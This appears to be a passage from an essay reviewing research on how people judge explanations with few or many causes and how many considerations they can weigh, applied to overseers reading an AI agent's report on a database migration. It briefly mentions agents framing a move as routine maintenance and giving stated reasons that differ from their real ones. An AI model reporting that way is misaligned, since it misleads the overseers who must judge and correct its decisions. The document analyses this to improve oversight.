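So far, each explanation has had to account for two or more symptoms. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo tested 544 adults, varying the number of effects and whether the causes acted together or alone. People preferred fewer causes most strongly when one cause could explain two separate effects and the alternative was a different cause for each. The preference was modest when there was one effect that two causes could produce only together, as when payments stop because a server and its standby have both failed. When either of the two causes could have produced the single effect alone, people preferred the explanation with more causes.

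That last preference can be a mistake too. Suppose queries are slow, and each of several independent faults affects 1 server in 10 and slows queries half the time. With two faults, queries stay fast only if neither takes effect, so they are slow 75% of the time. The odds for one particular fault against a pair of others are

(10 : 1) × (0.50 : 0.75) = 5 : 0.75

or about 7 to 1. The pair fits better, but not by nearly enough to make up for its rarity. When Liquin and Lombrozo supplied base rates and fits and made them equal for both explanations, the preference for one cause weakened and the preference for two sometimes turned into a preference for one. People's assumptions about probability evidently account for part of both preferences.

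Many everyday questions are about an outcome with several contributing causes. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes experiments on such questions that Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues published in 2017. One question was why China's population was not shrinking after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Another was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could afford the fine. A third answer combined the first two, and participants preferred it. Across six such questions, 75 of 90 participants rated the combined answers higher on average than the separate ones. Zemla and colleagues had already found that explanations taken from Reddit got better ratings when they included more independent causes.

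Zemla and colleagues suggested that readers want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. In Lombrozo's experiments, one disease was enough to do this, so a second could add nothing. Readers of everyday explanations also seem to have accepted the causes without checking them. One of the answers about China implied that the death rate had fallen, when it had risen slightly since the policy began.

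People also like explanations with more causes because they give more information about how things work. *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on explanations with and without mechanisms, meaning descriptions of how a cause produces its effect. For example, "the disk is failing" names a cause, and adding "so each read takes several attempts and queries pile up behind it" describes a mechanism. Mechanisms weakened people's preference for fewer causes. Zemla and colleagues argue that people often judge competing explanations by their probability, but that mechanisms let them judge by how fully an explanation describes what happened. An explanation with more causes has room for more mechanisms and gives a greater sense of understanding, whether or not the mechanisms are real.

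Lim and Oppenheimer tried to reconcile the two sets of findings by suggesting that people may want an explanation about as complex as the event. Alien diseases are simple events, while China's population is a complicated one. In the first of four studies, 286 people read short accounts of events such as a university's very good year. The simple version gave only the university's place in the top twenty, and the complex version added its graduates' success and its strong new students. People rated how complex they expected a satisfying explanation to be on a 9-point scale, and the ratings averaged 5.59 for the complex versions and 4.95 for the simple ones.

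In the second study, 201 people wrote their own explanations. Independent raters judged the explanations of complex events to be more complex than those of simpler events, and they were also longer, at 31 words against 26. But the number of causes was almost the same, at 1.29 against 1.26. People matched more complex events with more detail about the causes they gave rather than with more causes, so this study provides little evidence about simplicity in the sense of fewer causes.

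In the third study, 523 people rated a selection of these explanations. Satisfaction rose by 0.52 points with each extra point of complexity in the explanation for complex events, and by 0.24 for simple events. It rose even for simple events, where it would have fallen if people preferred simple explanations for them. The results suggest that people generally like fuller explanations, especially when the event is complex.

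Longer event descriptions might also have led people to expect longer explanations. In the fourth study, with 253 people, every event had two details, which were both good, both bad, or one of each. People expected the mixed events to need more complex explanations than the others (5.67 versus 5.15). Length can't explain that result, although the study measured only what people expected, not what satisfied them.

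If matching applies to decision reports, overseers will want more detail when a decision looks more complicated. An agent that introduces the database move as routine maintenance may lead its overseer to expect, and accept, less detail than the nine considerations warrant.

### Choosing among causes that are already known

In the elf stories, readers had to infer which diseases the elf had. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) points out that earlier research on simplicity, such as Lombrozo's, also concerned causal inference, while research on causal selection, where people already know all the causes, had asked only about single causes. Nobody had systematically tested how people judge an explanation that cites several known causes together, which the paper calls a *plural cause*.

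In their first experiment, they analysed 356 people's answers about a game. A player draws one ball from each of three boxes and wins if at least two are coloured. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 5% from one box, 50% from another and 95% from the third. A player called John drew a coloured ball from all three and won. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that John won because of each draw, each pair of draws, or all three.

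People knew everything that had happened, and they preferred the explanations that cited the most causes. One weakness is that the question about all three draws always came last. But the order of the other questions varied, and people generally rated pairs above single draws.

People also judged each pair as a unit. They rated the pair of 50% and 95% draws clearly higher than the pair of 50% and 5% draws, although the 5% and 95% draws got similar ratings on their own and so should have added about as much to a pair. This makes sense if people were thinking about how the game is usually won. The chance of drawing coloured balls from both the 50% and 95% boxes is 0.50 × 0.95, or 0.475, and the total chance of winning is 0.50, so 95% of wins include that pair.

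The second experiment, with 311 people, showed that adding a cause can also make an explanation worse. This game had four boxes, two with purple balls and two with yellow, and a player needed two balls of the same colour to win. In one round John drew both purple balls and one yellow ball, which did not contribute to his win. The explanation "both purple balls" got the maximum rating from 260 people, and every explanation that included the yellow ball scored lower than the same explanation without it.

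In another round John drew all four coloured balls, so either colour would have been enough. Although the yellow balls could now contribute, people still rated the purple pair above the purple pair plus one yellow ball. Pairs of one colour had an average rating of 7.02, compared with 4.90 for mixed pairs. An extra cause seems to raise an explanation's rating when it completes a set of causes that work together, and to lower it when it belongs to a different set.

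Similarly, the failing disk and the engineer's absence at the weekend together explain moving tonight, because the disk makes the move urgent and the absence rules out Saturday. The new server's tests are like the idle ball, and an overseer who understood the situation would probably prefer a report without them.

Losses produced a different pattern. When all four balls were white, one white ball of each colour was enough to lose, and a third was redundant. People still rated explanations with three white balls higher than those with two (7.37 versus 6.25). A tentative suggestion from Konuk and colleagues is that people think of losing as drawing white from every box, much as they take "the boys didn't do their homework" to mean that none of them did. If the pattern holds elsewhere, people may welcome redundant reasons when they ask why something failed.

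Konuk and colleagues see a trade-off in these results. An explanation with more causes describes more of what happened, but it also implies that the outcome depended on all of them together. If one of the causes mattered little, that implication is misleading, even when every statement in the explanation is true.

### What the overseer has to work out

A decision report involves both tasks. The agent selects which considerations to report, and the overseer has to infer whether the account is true. The overseer must judge whether the disk is failing and whether the disk is why the agent proposed moving tonight, since an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

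Johnson and colleagues cite other work in which people preferred to explain someone's behaviour by fewer goals, so the preference for a single fault may extend to how overseers explain an AI agent's motives. That work concerned human behaviour, and overseers may think about software differently.

The selection experiments are harder to apply to AI oversight. Konuk's participants knew the rules and had seen every draw, so they could recognise a cause that played no part in the outcome and rate the explanation lower. An overseer who knows only what is in the report can't do this reliably. With two minutes to read it, they may see thoroughness in padding that would annoy an expert.

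Readers of everyday explanations are more comparable to people overseeing an AI. They were given causes that someone else had selected, on a subject few of them knew well, and they rated explanations with more causes more highly. But a longer explanation also contains more statements that could be false. If each statement in a report has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that three are all true is 0.95³, or 86%, and the chance for nine is 0.95⁹, or 63%. One false statement doesn't necessarily make the decision wrong, but an overseer who feels surer because there are nine reasons has at least partly misread the evidence.

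The direction of the bias may therefore depend on what the overseer is asked. The experiments suggest that people asked to infer what is wrong with the server will lean towards too few causes. They may lean towards more causes when asked whether an explanation of the decision is good, because that question leads them to judge how complete it is. The most important question is whether the database should move tonight, which is different from both.

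That question also involves reasons against the move, and most of these experiments included nothing comparable. The closest evidence comes from Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analyses of persuasion, which Lim and Oppenheimer summarise. People preferred two-sided arguments to one-sided ones, especially when the argument refuted the opposing view instead of only acknowledging it. An overseer may therefore respond well to "Salary payments start at six, but the move takes only an hour." The sentence is reassuring, and the hour may be wrong, but the overseer learns about the salary run from it and has an estimate to question.

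## How many considerations a person can weigh at once

An overseer who prefers neither few causes nor many might still be unable to use nine considerations in two minutes. The best-known estimate of how much people can keep in mind is seven items, and a more recent one is about four. Neither number sets a limit on the length of a decision report, because the limit depends on what the reader has to do with the items. People can handle different numbers of facts when holding them in memory, relating them to one another, or weighing them in turn from a page.

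### Holding facts in memory

In *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, the psychologist George Miller (1956) asked whether memory is limited by the number of items or by the amount of information they carry. Information is measured in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A digit from 0 to 9 carries about 3.3 bits, and a word picked at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. People can usually repeat about seven digits, or 23 bits. If memory held a fixed amount of information, they could repeat only two or three of the words. In an experiment Miller describes, they repeated about five words, or 50 bits, but only about nine binary digits (0s and 1s), or 9 bits. The amount of information varied more than fivefold while the number of items less than doubled, so Miller concluded that the limit is on the number of items.

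George Miller called the items a person holds in short-term memory *chunks*. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, defines a chunk as a collection of concepts with strong links to one another and much weaker links to the other chunks in use. The string "fbicbsibmirs" has twelve letters, but a reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember. People can also learn new ways of chunking. Miller reports a demonstration in which Sidney Smith taught 20 people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 might become 5. After five or ten minutes of study, they could repeat longer strings than before, although the gain was smaller than expected.

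Someone who repeats seven digits is probably holding fewer than seven separate chunks. They may have grouped some of the digits, or silently repeated a few (*rehearsal*) while attending to the rest. Cowan looked for experiments that prevented both. To block rehearsal, experimenters had people repeat one irrelevant word while the items appeared. To block chunking, they presented more items than people had time to group, or drew people's attention elsewhere until the test. The items also had to be familiar and unconnected, since people split a nonsense word into syllables and merge a symmetrical pattern of dots into one shape. Under these conditions people held three to five chunks on average, and individuals ranged from two to six.

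George Miller had suspected something similar. In emails quoted in Cowan (2015), *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect*, he recalled thinking in 1954 that people reached the usual seven items by rehearsing the beginning of a list while the end still echoed in memory.

Researchers still disagree about what happens when there are too many items. One view is that memory has a fixed number of slots. Suppose someone with four slots glimpses eight coloured squares and must then say whether one of them, picked at random, has changed. Half the time that square is in a slot and the answer is right. Otherwise the person guesses, and half the guesses are right:

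4/8 + (4/8 × 1/2) = 75%

The other view is that memory is a shared resource, which people can spread over all eight squares. They then remember something about every colour, but too vaguely to notice a small change. A slot model predicted people's scores accurately in a study covered in Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found*. But people seem to hold fewer items when the items are complicated, which counts against the slot model. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites estimates of four or five for colours and only one or two for shaded cubes. A defender of slots could reply that a shaded cube is several chunks.

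Monkeys may have separate capacities of about two objects each for the left and right halves of their vision. In an experiment described by MIT News, each capacity worked like a shared pool. A psychologist who commented on the result cautioned that similar studies of people had not found such a sharp division.

People also mix up the items they remember. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. They made more errors with longer lists, mostly giving another word from the same list and very rarely one that was not on it. They still knew the words but had lost track of which went where. An overseer working from memory might remember "six o'clock" and "Saturday" but be unsure which belongs to the salary run.

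An overseer reading a page seldom has to work from memory. When Cowan estimated the limit of about four chunks, he excluded experiments in which the items stayed in view, because people can recall a few, look again and reuse the same capacity. That limit matters more when the facts scroll off the screen, as they do in a long trace, or when the approval box covers them.

### Relating facts to one another

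Keeping the page of considerations in view helps less when they *interact*, meaning that the weight of one depends on another. Considerations are *additive* if each counts for the same amount whatever the others are.

Suppose a bar graph shows how long it takes to move a database. A rehearsal saves 60 minutes when no expert is present and 10 minutes when one is, so rehearsal and expertise interact, and the size of the interaction is 60 − 10 = 50 minutes. The graph needs four bars, one for each combination of the two factors. Adding a third factor, such as whether the database is large, doubles the bars to eight, and the reader now has to check whether the interaction differs between large and small databases. Each further yes-or-no factor doubles the bars, to 2⁴ = 16 for four factors and 2⁵ = 32 for five.

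Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, used graphs of made-up variables to measure how many factors people can relate at once. According to the journal's press release, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), the participants were 30 academics who were used to interpreting this kind of data. Each problem had a set of graphs and an incomplete written description of the pattern. Participants completed the description against a timer and then said how confident they were. The interactions involved two to five variables.

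The academics were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. One said afterwards, "I kept losing information," and another, quoted in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), said that everything fell apart and they had to go back. Their confidence fell along with their accuracy, so they evidently noticed they were struggling.

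The number of bars is not what makes these problems hard, since people read graphs with 16 bars all the time. If four factors are additive, a reader can describe all 16 bars with one starting value and one effect for each factor, five numbers in all. If everything interacts, the reader also needs an adjustment for each of the six pairs, each of the four sets of three, and the full set of four:

1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 16

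| Yes-or-no factors | Numbers needed if additive | Numbers needed if all interact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 |

To see a four-way interaction in the graph, a reader has to find eight differences between pairs of bars, then the four differences between those, then the two differences between those four, and then compare the last two. Each step uses the results of the one before, which the graph doesn't show. A reader who wrote those results down could probably have handled five factors, given enough time.

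Researchers dispute whether this limit is different from the one on memory, though an overseer would have the same trouble either way. Cowan suggested a single limit of about four chunks on what a person can attend to at once. Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2001), in *Processing capacity limits are not explained by storage limits*, objected that a limit on storing items doesn't explain a limit on processing them. The graph experiment gives them some support, because the academics could refer to the graphs. But people who "kept losing information" may have been forgetting their intermediate results, which is a storage failure.

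Halford and colleagues chose made-up variables to make chunking difficult, and interactions because people can't easily split them into smaller problems, so their result describes an unusually hard case. In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 220 students an easier task, which was to put letters in order from statements such as "B < G, G > K, B < K" without taking notes. The students averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. Four letters were probably easy because people can build a ranking by fitting in one letter at a time, whereas relating four things is hard when none of them can be settled before the others.

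### Nine separate reasons

When reasons are additive, a person can always assess them one at a time. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, describe the standard theory of how people ought to choose between options with several attributes, such as apartments that differ in price and distance from work. The chooser rates each option on each attribute, gives each attribute a weight, and picks the option with the highest weighted total.

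The overseer of the database could do this by keeping a running total. In the table, positive points favour moving tonight and negative points favour Saturday. The points are invented, and the example assumes that the reasons can be added together.

| Consideration | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The old disk is logging errors | +4 | 4 |
| The engineer is on duty tonight and away at the weekend | +1 | 5 |
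| Salary payments start at six | −3 | 2 |
| Nobody has rehearsed restoring the backup | −3 | −1 |
| The new server has passed its tests | 0 | −1 |

At each line, the overseer needs only the total so far and the reason in front of them. The other four considerations would add four more steps, none harder than the earlier ones. Someone who can handle only four chunks, or four interacting variables, at once can therefore still work through a report with more than four lines. Time is the tighter constraint, since two minutes for nine reasons leaves about 13 seconds each, including any time spent checking whether a reason is true.

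A person who keeps a running total still has to remember it. In *Strategy-dependent effects of working-memory limitations on human perceptual decision-making*, people reported either locations they had seen or an average they had worked out from several locations. Working-memory limits impaired the averages too, whether the locations had appeared together or one after another. An overseer who writes down the total avoids some of this impairment.

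Considering all the reasons at once would be faster but less precise. George Miller describes an experiment in which listeners rated six aspects of each tone, including its pitch, loudness and location. Together the ratings conveyed 7.2 bits of information, or 1.2 bits per aspect, which is only slightly more than it takes to tell high from low. Listeners who judged only pitch managed 2.5 bits, enough to tell five or six pitches apart. Someone who tries to weigh nine reasons together may similarly register only which side each one supports, although judging reasons is not much like judging sounds.

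That would be a serious loss, because the nine reasons differ in weight. Counting the reasons in the table without weighing them gives two for tonight and two for Saturday. *Democrats and Republicans choose solar panels in very similar ways* describes another shortcut, *take-the-best*, in which a person looks at the most important attribute and, if the options differ on it, chooses on that alone. The disk is the heaviest reason in the table, so take-the-best favours moving tonight, whereas the weighted total favours Saturday.

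Researchers use the same kind of disagreement to find out how people choose. In *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task* (2024), participants saw a table of three washing machines, with plus signs showing how important each feature was. In the hardest version, weighting every feature led to one machine, counting the features to another, and take-the-best to the third. A shortcut led to the wrong machine even though everything a participant needed was on the screen. An overseer who can see all nine considerations may make the same mistake by stopping at the disk.

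### Four reasons that depend on one another

Now suppose the report gives only four considerations, but they interact. They are whether the disk will fail before Saturday, whether the backup works, whether the engineer on duty could rebuild the database by hand if the move goes wrong tonight, and whether there would be time to do it before six.

A bad backup is a reason to move tonight, because a disk failure would destroy the data. It is also a reason not to move, because nobody could restore the data if the move damaged it. The engineer's skill reduces the danger of a failed move only if she has time to use it, and it hardly matters if the backup works. Her skill might be worth three points when the backup is bad and there is plenty of time, and none otherwise. An overseer who always gave it one point would be wrong in every case.

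These four considerations would take up less than half the space of the nine, but they could easily be harder to judge. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 16 combinations, as many as in the four-way graphs that the academics struggled with.

The overseer may not have to consider all 16 combinations. Each fact that someone can establish beforehand halves the number. If it is certain that the engineer can do the work and that there is time for it, only the disk and the backup remain uncertain, which leaves four combinations. The academics in Halford's study could not reduce the number this way, because they had to describe the whole pattern rather than decide one case.

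The overseer can also split the decision into parts, which *Planning Following Stroke*, a paper that uses Halford's theory, calls *segmentation*. One part is the harm that waiting might cause, which depends on the disk and the backup. The other is the harm that a failed move might cause, which depends on the backup, the engineer and the time. The overseer can then compare the two answers without relating more than three facts at once. The backup has to appear in both parts because it affects the decision in opposite ways. This split leaves out who would carry out the move on Saturday.

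Segmentation works here because the disk doesn't affect how easily the engineer could repair a failed move. If she needed to read the old disk to rebuild the database, the two halves would depend on each other. An overseer might not know about this dependence unless it was in the report.

Overloaded people sometimes simplify without meaning to. In the University of Queensland's account of the graph study, Halford warned that a worker with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simpler version of the task and decide wrongly, especially under time pressure or in unusual circumstances. The experiment didn't test this. But an overseer with two minutes is under that kind of time pressure, and an obvious way to simplify is to add up reasons as if they didn't interact.

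### What expertise changes

Experts can take in more because their chunks are larger. Cowan cites Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon's finding that expert chess players use larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. An experienced database engineer might recognise "an untested backup on the night before payday" as one familiar kind of trouble, while a newcomer would see three facts and have to work out how they are connected.

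This advantage is confined to what the expert knows. Live Science mentions a man who could repeat up to 80 digits in order but remembered about as many words as anyone else. The academics in the graph study were practised at reading interactions but still could not handle five unfamiliar variables. Halford said in a statement from the University of Queensland (1998) that people who run into this difficulty typically have all the knowledge and skill they need but must integrate too much in a single decision. An expert overseer is therefore likely to do best with routine requests, and to lose much of the advantage when familiar facts combine in new ways.

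Knowledge can also make relations easier to handle by combining several quantities into one, but the combined quantity doesn't show how they are related. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can read speed from a dial without thinking about distance or time. To work out how the speed would change if the same journey took longer, the driver has to consider both again.

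An agent's report can also combine several facts into one chunk. "The risk of a failed move is low" may correctly summarize the facts about the backup, the engineer and the time available. But if the move starts two hours late, the overseer can't tell from that sentence whether the risk is still low. An expert could work it out, but only with the three facts.

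## Choosing how many reasons to report

An agent that has weighed nine considerations can report all nine, only the most important, or any number in between. The right number depends on how sharply the weights drop from one reason to the next. If one reason far outweighs the rest, the overseer loses little by not seeing the others. But several small reasons on one side can together outweigh a few large ones on the other.

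Suppose three considerations favour moving the database tonight, by 4, 3 and 2.5 points, and the other six favour Saturday by 1.5 points each. (These weights are new, though just as invented as the earlier ones, and every consideration now favours one date or the other.) The *margin* is how far the considerations for a decision outweigh those against it:

(4 + 3 + 2.5) − (6 × 1.5) = 9.5 − 9 = +0.5

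Tonight is the better date, but only slightly. A report with only the three largest reasons would identify the right date but show a margin of +9.5, which is 19 times the true one, so the overseer would not realize how close the decision was.

| Reasons reported, heaviest first | Margin the overseer sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | +4 |
| 2 | +7 |
| 3 | +9.5 |
| 4 | +8 |
| 6 | +5 |
| 7 | +3.5 |
| 9 | +0.5 |

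Adding reasons doesn't always make the report more accurate. The second and third reasons move the visible margin further from the true one, and the visible margin isn't more accurate than it was with one reason until the report includes seven.

A margin of 0.5 is a concern because the weights are estimates. If they were exact, the two dates would be almost equally good. But if the disk errors should count for 3 points instead of 4, the margin falls to −0.5 and Saturday is better. With a margin of 9.5, the same correction would leave 8.5 and the choice would not change. An overseer who knows the margin can therefore tell whether a doubt about one reason is worth a phone call.

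### When the heaviest reason settles the direction

Now suppose there are four reasons, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones: 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. Weights like these are called *noncompensatory*, because the smaller reasons can never make up for a larger one. Even if the other three all oppose the first, it wins:

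8 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 1

The condition applies to every weight, not just the largest, because the heaviest consideration sometimes favours neither option, and the next heaviest then determines the choice in the same way.

Someone who knows only the first reason and the size of the other weights can be sure of the direction but not the margin. The first reason alone suggests a margin of 8. The true margin here is 1, and it would have been 15 if the other three reasons had agreed with the first.

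The database weights don't meet the condition, since the largest is 4 and the others add up to 14.5. But the same comparison works for longer reports. The reported reasons determine the direction once their combined margin is larger than the total weight of the reasons left out. Two reasons have a margin of 7 against an omitted weight of 11.5, which isn't enough. Three have a margin of 9.5 against 9, so the report needs at least three reasons.

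That number is sensitive to small changes in the weights. If each of the six small reasons weighed 1.6 points instead of 1.5, they would total 9.6 and Saturday would win by 0.1. The three-reason report would look the same but would be wrong. An agent that listed its reasons in order of weight would have to list all nine before the direction was certain.

Adding the line "Six smaller reasons, worth 9 points together, favour Saturday" would fix much of this. The overseer would then have the true margin in four lines. But they couldn't check the 9 points or see that the salary run is one of the six reasons. The line would correct a false impression of certainty but give the overseer little help in finding a mistake.

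This arithmetic is idealised, because agents built on language models do not expose weights like these. An overseer can ask such an agent to score its reasons, but the scores are also generated text and may reflect what produced the proposal no better than the stated reasons do. The considerations may also interact, in which case no fixed set of weights is right. The arithmetic mainly shows that the dangerous situations are those with a few strong reasons on one side and many weak ones on the other.

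### The case for a few reasons

Some psychologists argue that one good reason is often enough. Their main example is a shortcut called *take-the-best*. The full version has a person rank the available cues (facts that help predict the answer) by *validity*. If a cue separates the two options in 100 comparisons and points to the right one in 90 of them, its validity is 90%. The person looks at the most valid cue first, moves to the next only if the options don't differ on it, and stops at the first difference. In a rival method, *tallying*, the person counts the cues in favour of each option and gives them all equal weight.

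*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested these methods on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The test used all 83 cities with a population above 100,000 and nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether the city had a football team in the top division. When only one of two cities had such a team, it was the larger one 87% of the time. The methods were applied by simulated people, who differed in how many cities they had heard of and how much they knew about them. Those using take-the-best chose a city without checking any of the nine cues if it was the only one of the two they had heard of.

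Averaged over all these levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time. Tallying scored 65.6%, and multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the best-fitting weight for each cue, scored 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 pieces of information out of a possible 20, so ignoring most of the evidence did not reduce accuracy here. But tallying, which ignores the weights, was almost as accurate, so the result supports counting all the reasons nearly as well as it supports using one.

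German cities might have been a lucky choice. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes a wider comparison, published by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein in 1999, that covered 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries and rainfall. One data set concerned homelessness in 50 US cities, where the most valid cue was rent control. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so take-the-best correctly predicts more homelessness in Los Angeles. Chicago and New Orleans both lacked it, so take-the-best uses the next cue, a low rate of vacant housing, and correctly predicts more homelessness in Chicago. Both take-the-best and tallying wrongly predict more homelessness in New York than in Chicago, take-the-best because New York had rent control, and tallying because New York had five of the six cues and Chicago had four.

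Each method learned from half of the cases in a data set and then made predictions about the other half. These are the averages over all 20 data sets.

| Method | Cues used | Accuracy on the cases it learned from | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights for all cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Cues in random order, stopping at the first difference | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

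Regression did best on the cases it was fitted to, but its score fell nine points on new ones. Because there were few cases to fit, its weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample. Take-the-best estimates less from the data, so it is less prone to this error.

Noncompensatory weights can't fully explain its success, because real weights met that condition in only 4 of the 20 data sets. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek fitted many weighted sums to each of 51 data sets. On average, 17% of the sums for a data set had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the data sets fewer than 1% did. Yet in the typical data set, the first cue that separated two options agreed with the full weighted sum in 85% of comparisons, or 96% when all cues were yes-or-no.

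They agree so often because real cues seldom conflict in a way that matters. Şimşek illustrates this with two piles of coins. The first has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the second has 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first is ahead at every stage of a running count that starts with the most valuable coins: 6 to 3, then 10 to 8, then 12 to 9. The first pile must therefore be worth more, and we can tell without knowing the coins' exact values. With yes-or-no cues, this pattern or an exact tie held in 89% of comparisons in the typical data set.

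Şimşek also tested the weighted sum more fairly, using a form of regression that limits extreme weights. Deciding on one cue was then no longer more accurate on average. In the typical data set, it was 96% as accurate as the weighted sum with numerical cues and almost exactly as accurate with yes-or-no cues.

So one reason is usually enough to identify the better option, at least in comparisons like these. But none of these studies measured whether it also shows how much better that option is. Someone could use take-the-best on a thousand database moves, choose the better date nearly every time, and still not know which choices were close. The comparisons also came from whole data sets, including all the easy pairs. An overseer sees the requests that somebody thought worth a person's time. I expect the reasons to conflict more often in those requests, though no study here tests this.

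Professionals may rely on very few cues too. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a method that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk using at most three yes-or-no questions. It was more accurate than statistical methods with up to 19 variables. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami tried to predict bail decisions in two courts. A simple shortcut predicted them better than a model that weighed all the relevant facts, as the judges were supposed to do. The judges' decisions followed what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had done, and those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the facts of the case.

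This is as much a warning about single reasons as a point in their favour. An overseer who approves a request because an automated check has already passed it decides the same way those judges did. It is also unclear how common the habit is. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) analysed 639 traffic court files without fixing the number of variables in each model in advance, and did not reproduce Dhami's result.

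People can also weigh several qualities quickly when they are told how much each one matters. In *Fast and effective*, 26 participants made 600 choices between two job candidates, who differed on three, four or five qualities of stated importance. They took about a second and a half per choice and were right about 86% of the time. The analysis classed 59% of them as weighing every quality and 29% as using take-the-best. Unlike an overseer, the participants didn't have to question the weights or the scores.

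### The case for adding up small reasons

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that people should choose the cues and let a formula add them up. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed studies in which experts and formulas used the same information to predict the same outcomes. A formula is "improper" if nobody has worked out the best weights for its cues. The simplest improper formula puts all the cues on a comparable scale and weights them equally.

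In one study, 80 psychology students predicted the first-year grades of 90 other students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Weighting the ten measures equally gave a correlation of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that regression gave on new cases. In another study, an admissions committee's ratings of students had a correlation of 0.19 with later faculty ratings, while an equally weighted sum of three measures had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, but equal weighting also predicted better than people did in the other studies that Dawes tabulated.

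Equal weights work because moderate errors in the weights matter less than one would think. Take two unrelated cues, X and Y, measured on the same scale. One person scores the options as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y, so they disagree completely about which cue is more important. Their scores still have a correlation of

(1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (1² + 2²) = 4/5 = 0.8

Omitting a cue can do more damage than misjudging its weight, particularly when the omitted cues all point the same way. Several weak cues together can also be more accurate than one stronger cue. If nine cues are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 73% of the time, compared with 70% for a single cue that is right 70% of the time. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues agree that equal weighting becomes more accurate than take-the-best when cues are plentiful.

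The cues' independence matters a great deal. If all nine come from one error log and the log is wrong, they are all wrong, and the majority is no better than any one of them. Nine reasons in a decision report may amount to only four if six of them rest on the same measurement.

Dawes's article also has an example that favours a single reason. Forty-three loan officers tried to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios they had requested. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better. The loan officers and the admissions committee both combined their information badly, whether the best alternative used one cue or several.

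Dawes's explanation was that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded its features, and rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had recorded did.

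If overseers are like those doctors, they are more useful for noticing missing or wrong considerations than for adding up the ones they have. That favours nine reasons in a few words each over three reasons explained at length. An engineer who sees nine short entries may notice that none mentions the tax filing due at midnight. With only three entries, the engineer can't tell whether the agent overlooked the filing or considered it and left it out. However, weak reasons among the nine can dilute strong ones in a reader's mind, as they did in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment.

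People can learn from experience when one reason is enough. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, which Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues recount, participants used six cues to judge which of two companies was the better credit risk. For some participants, the one-reason rule take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time, and for others a weighted sum did. With feedback, the first group's choices came to fit take-the-best more often and the second group's less often. Overseers will rarely get feedback this clear, because when they approve an AI's recommendation and it goes well, they never find out how the alternative would have gone.

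### Models with two features or eight

Researchers have also tested directly whether people do better with fewer factors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices using a statistical model. The model used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, for some participants and eight for others. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prices, and others could not. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

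People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

The two-feature model used only two features, so its short explanation was complete, whereas a report that gives three of a decision's nine reasons omits six. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the danger in the database example, where the omitted reasons nearly cancel the reported ones.

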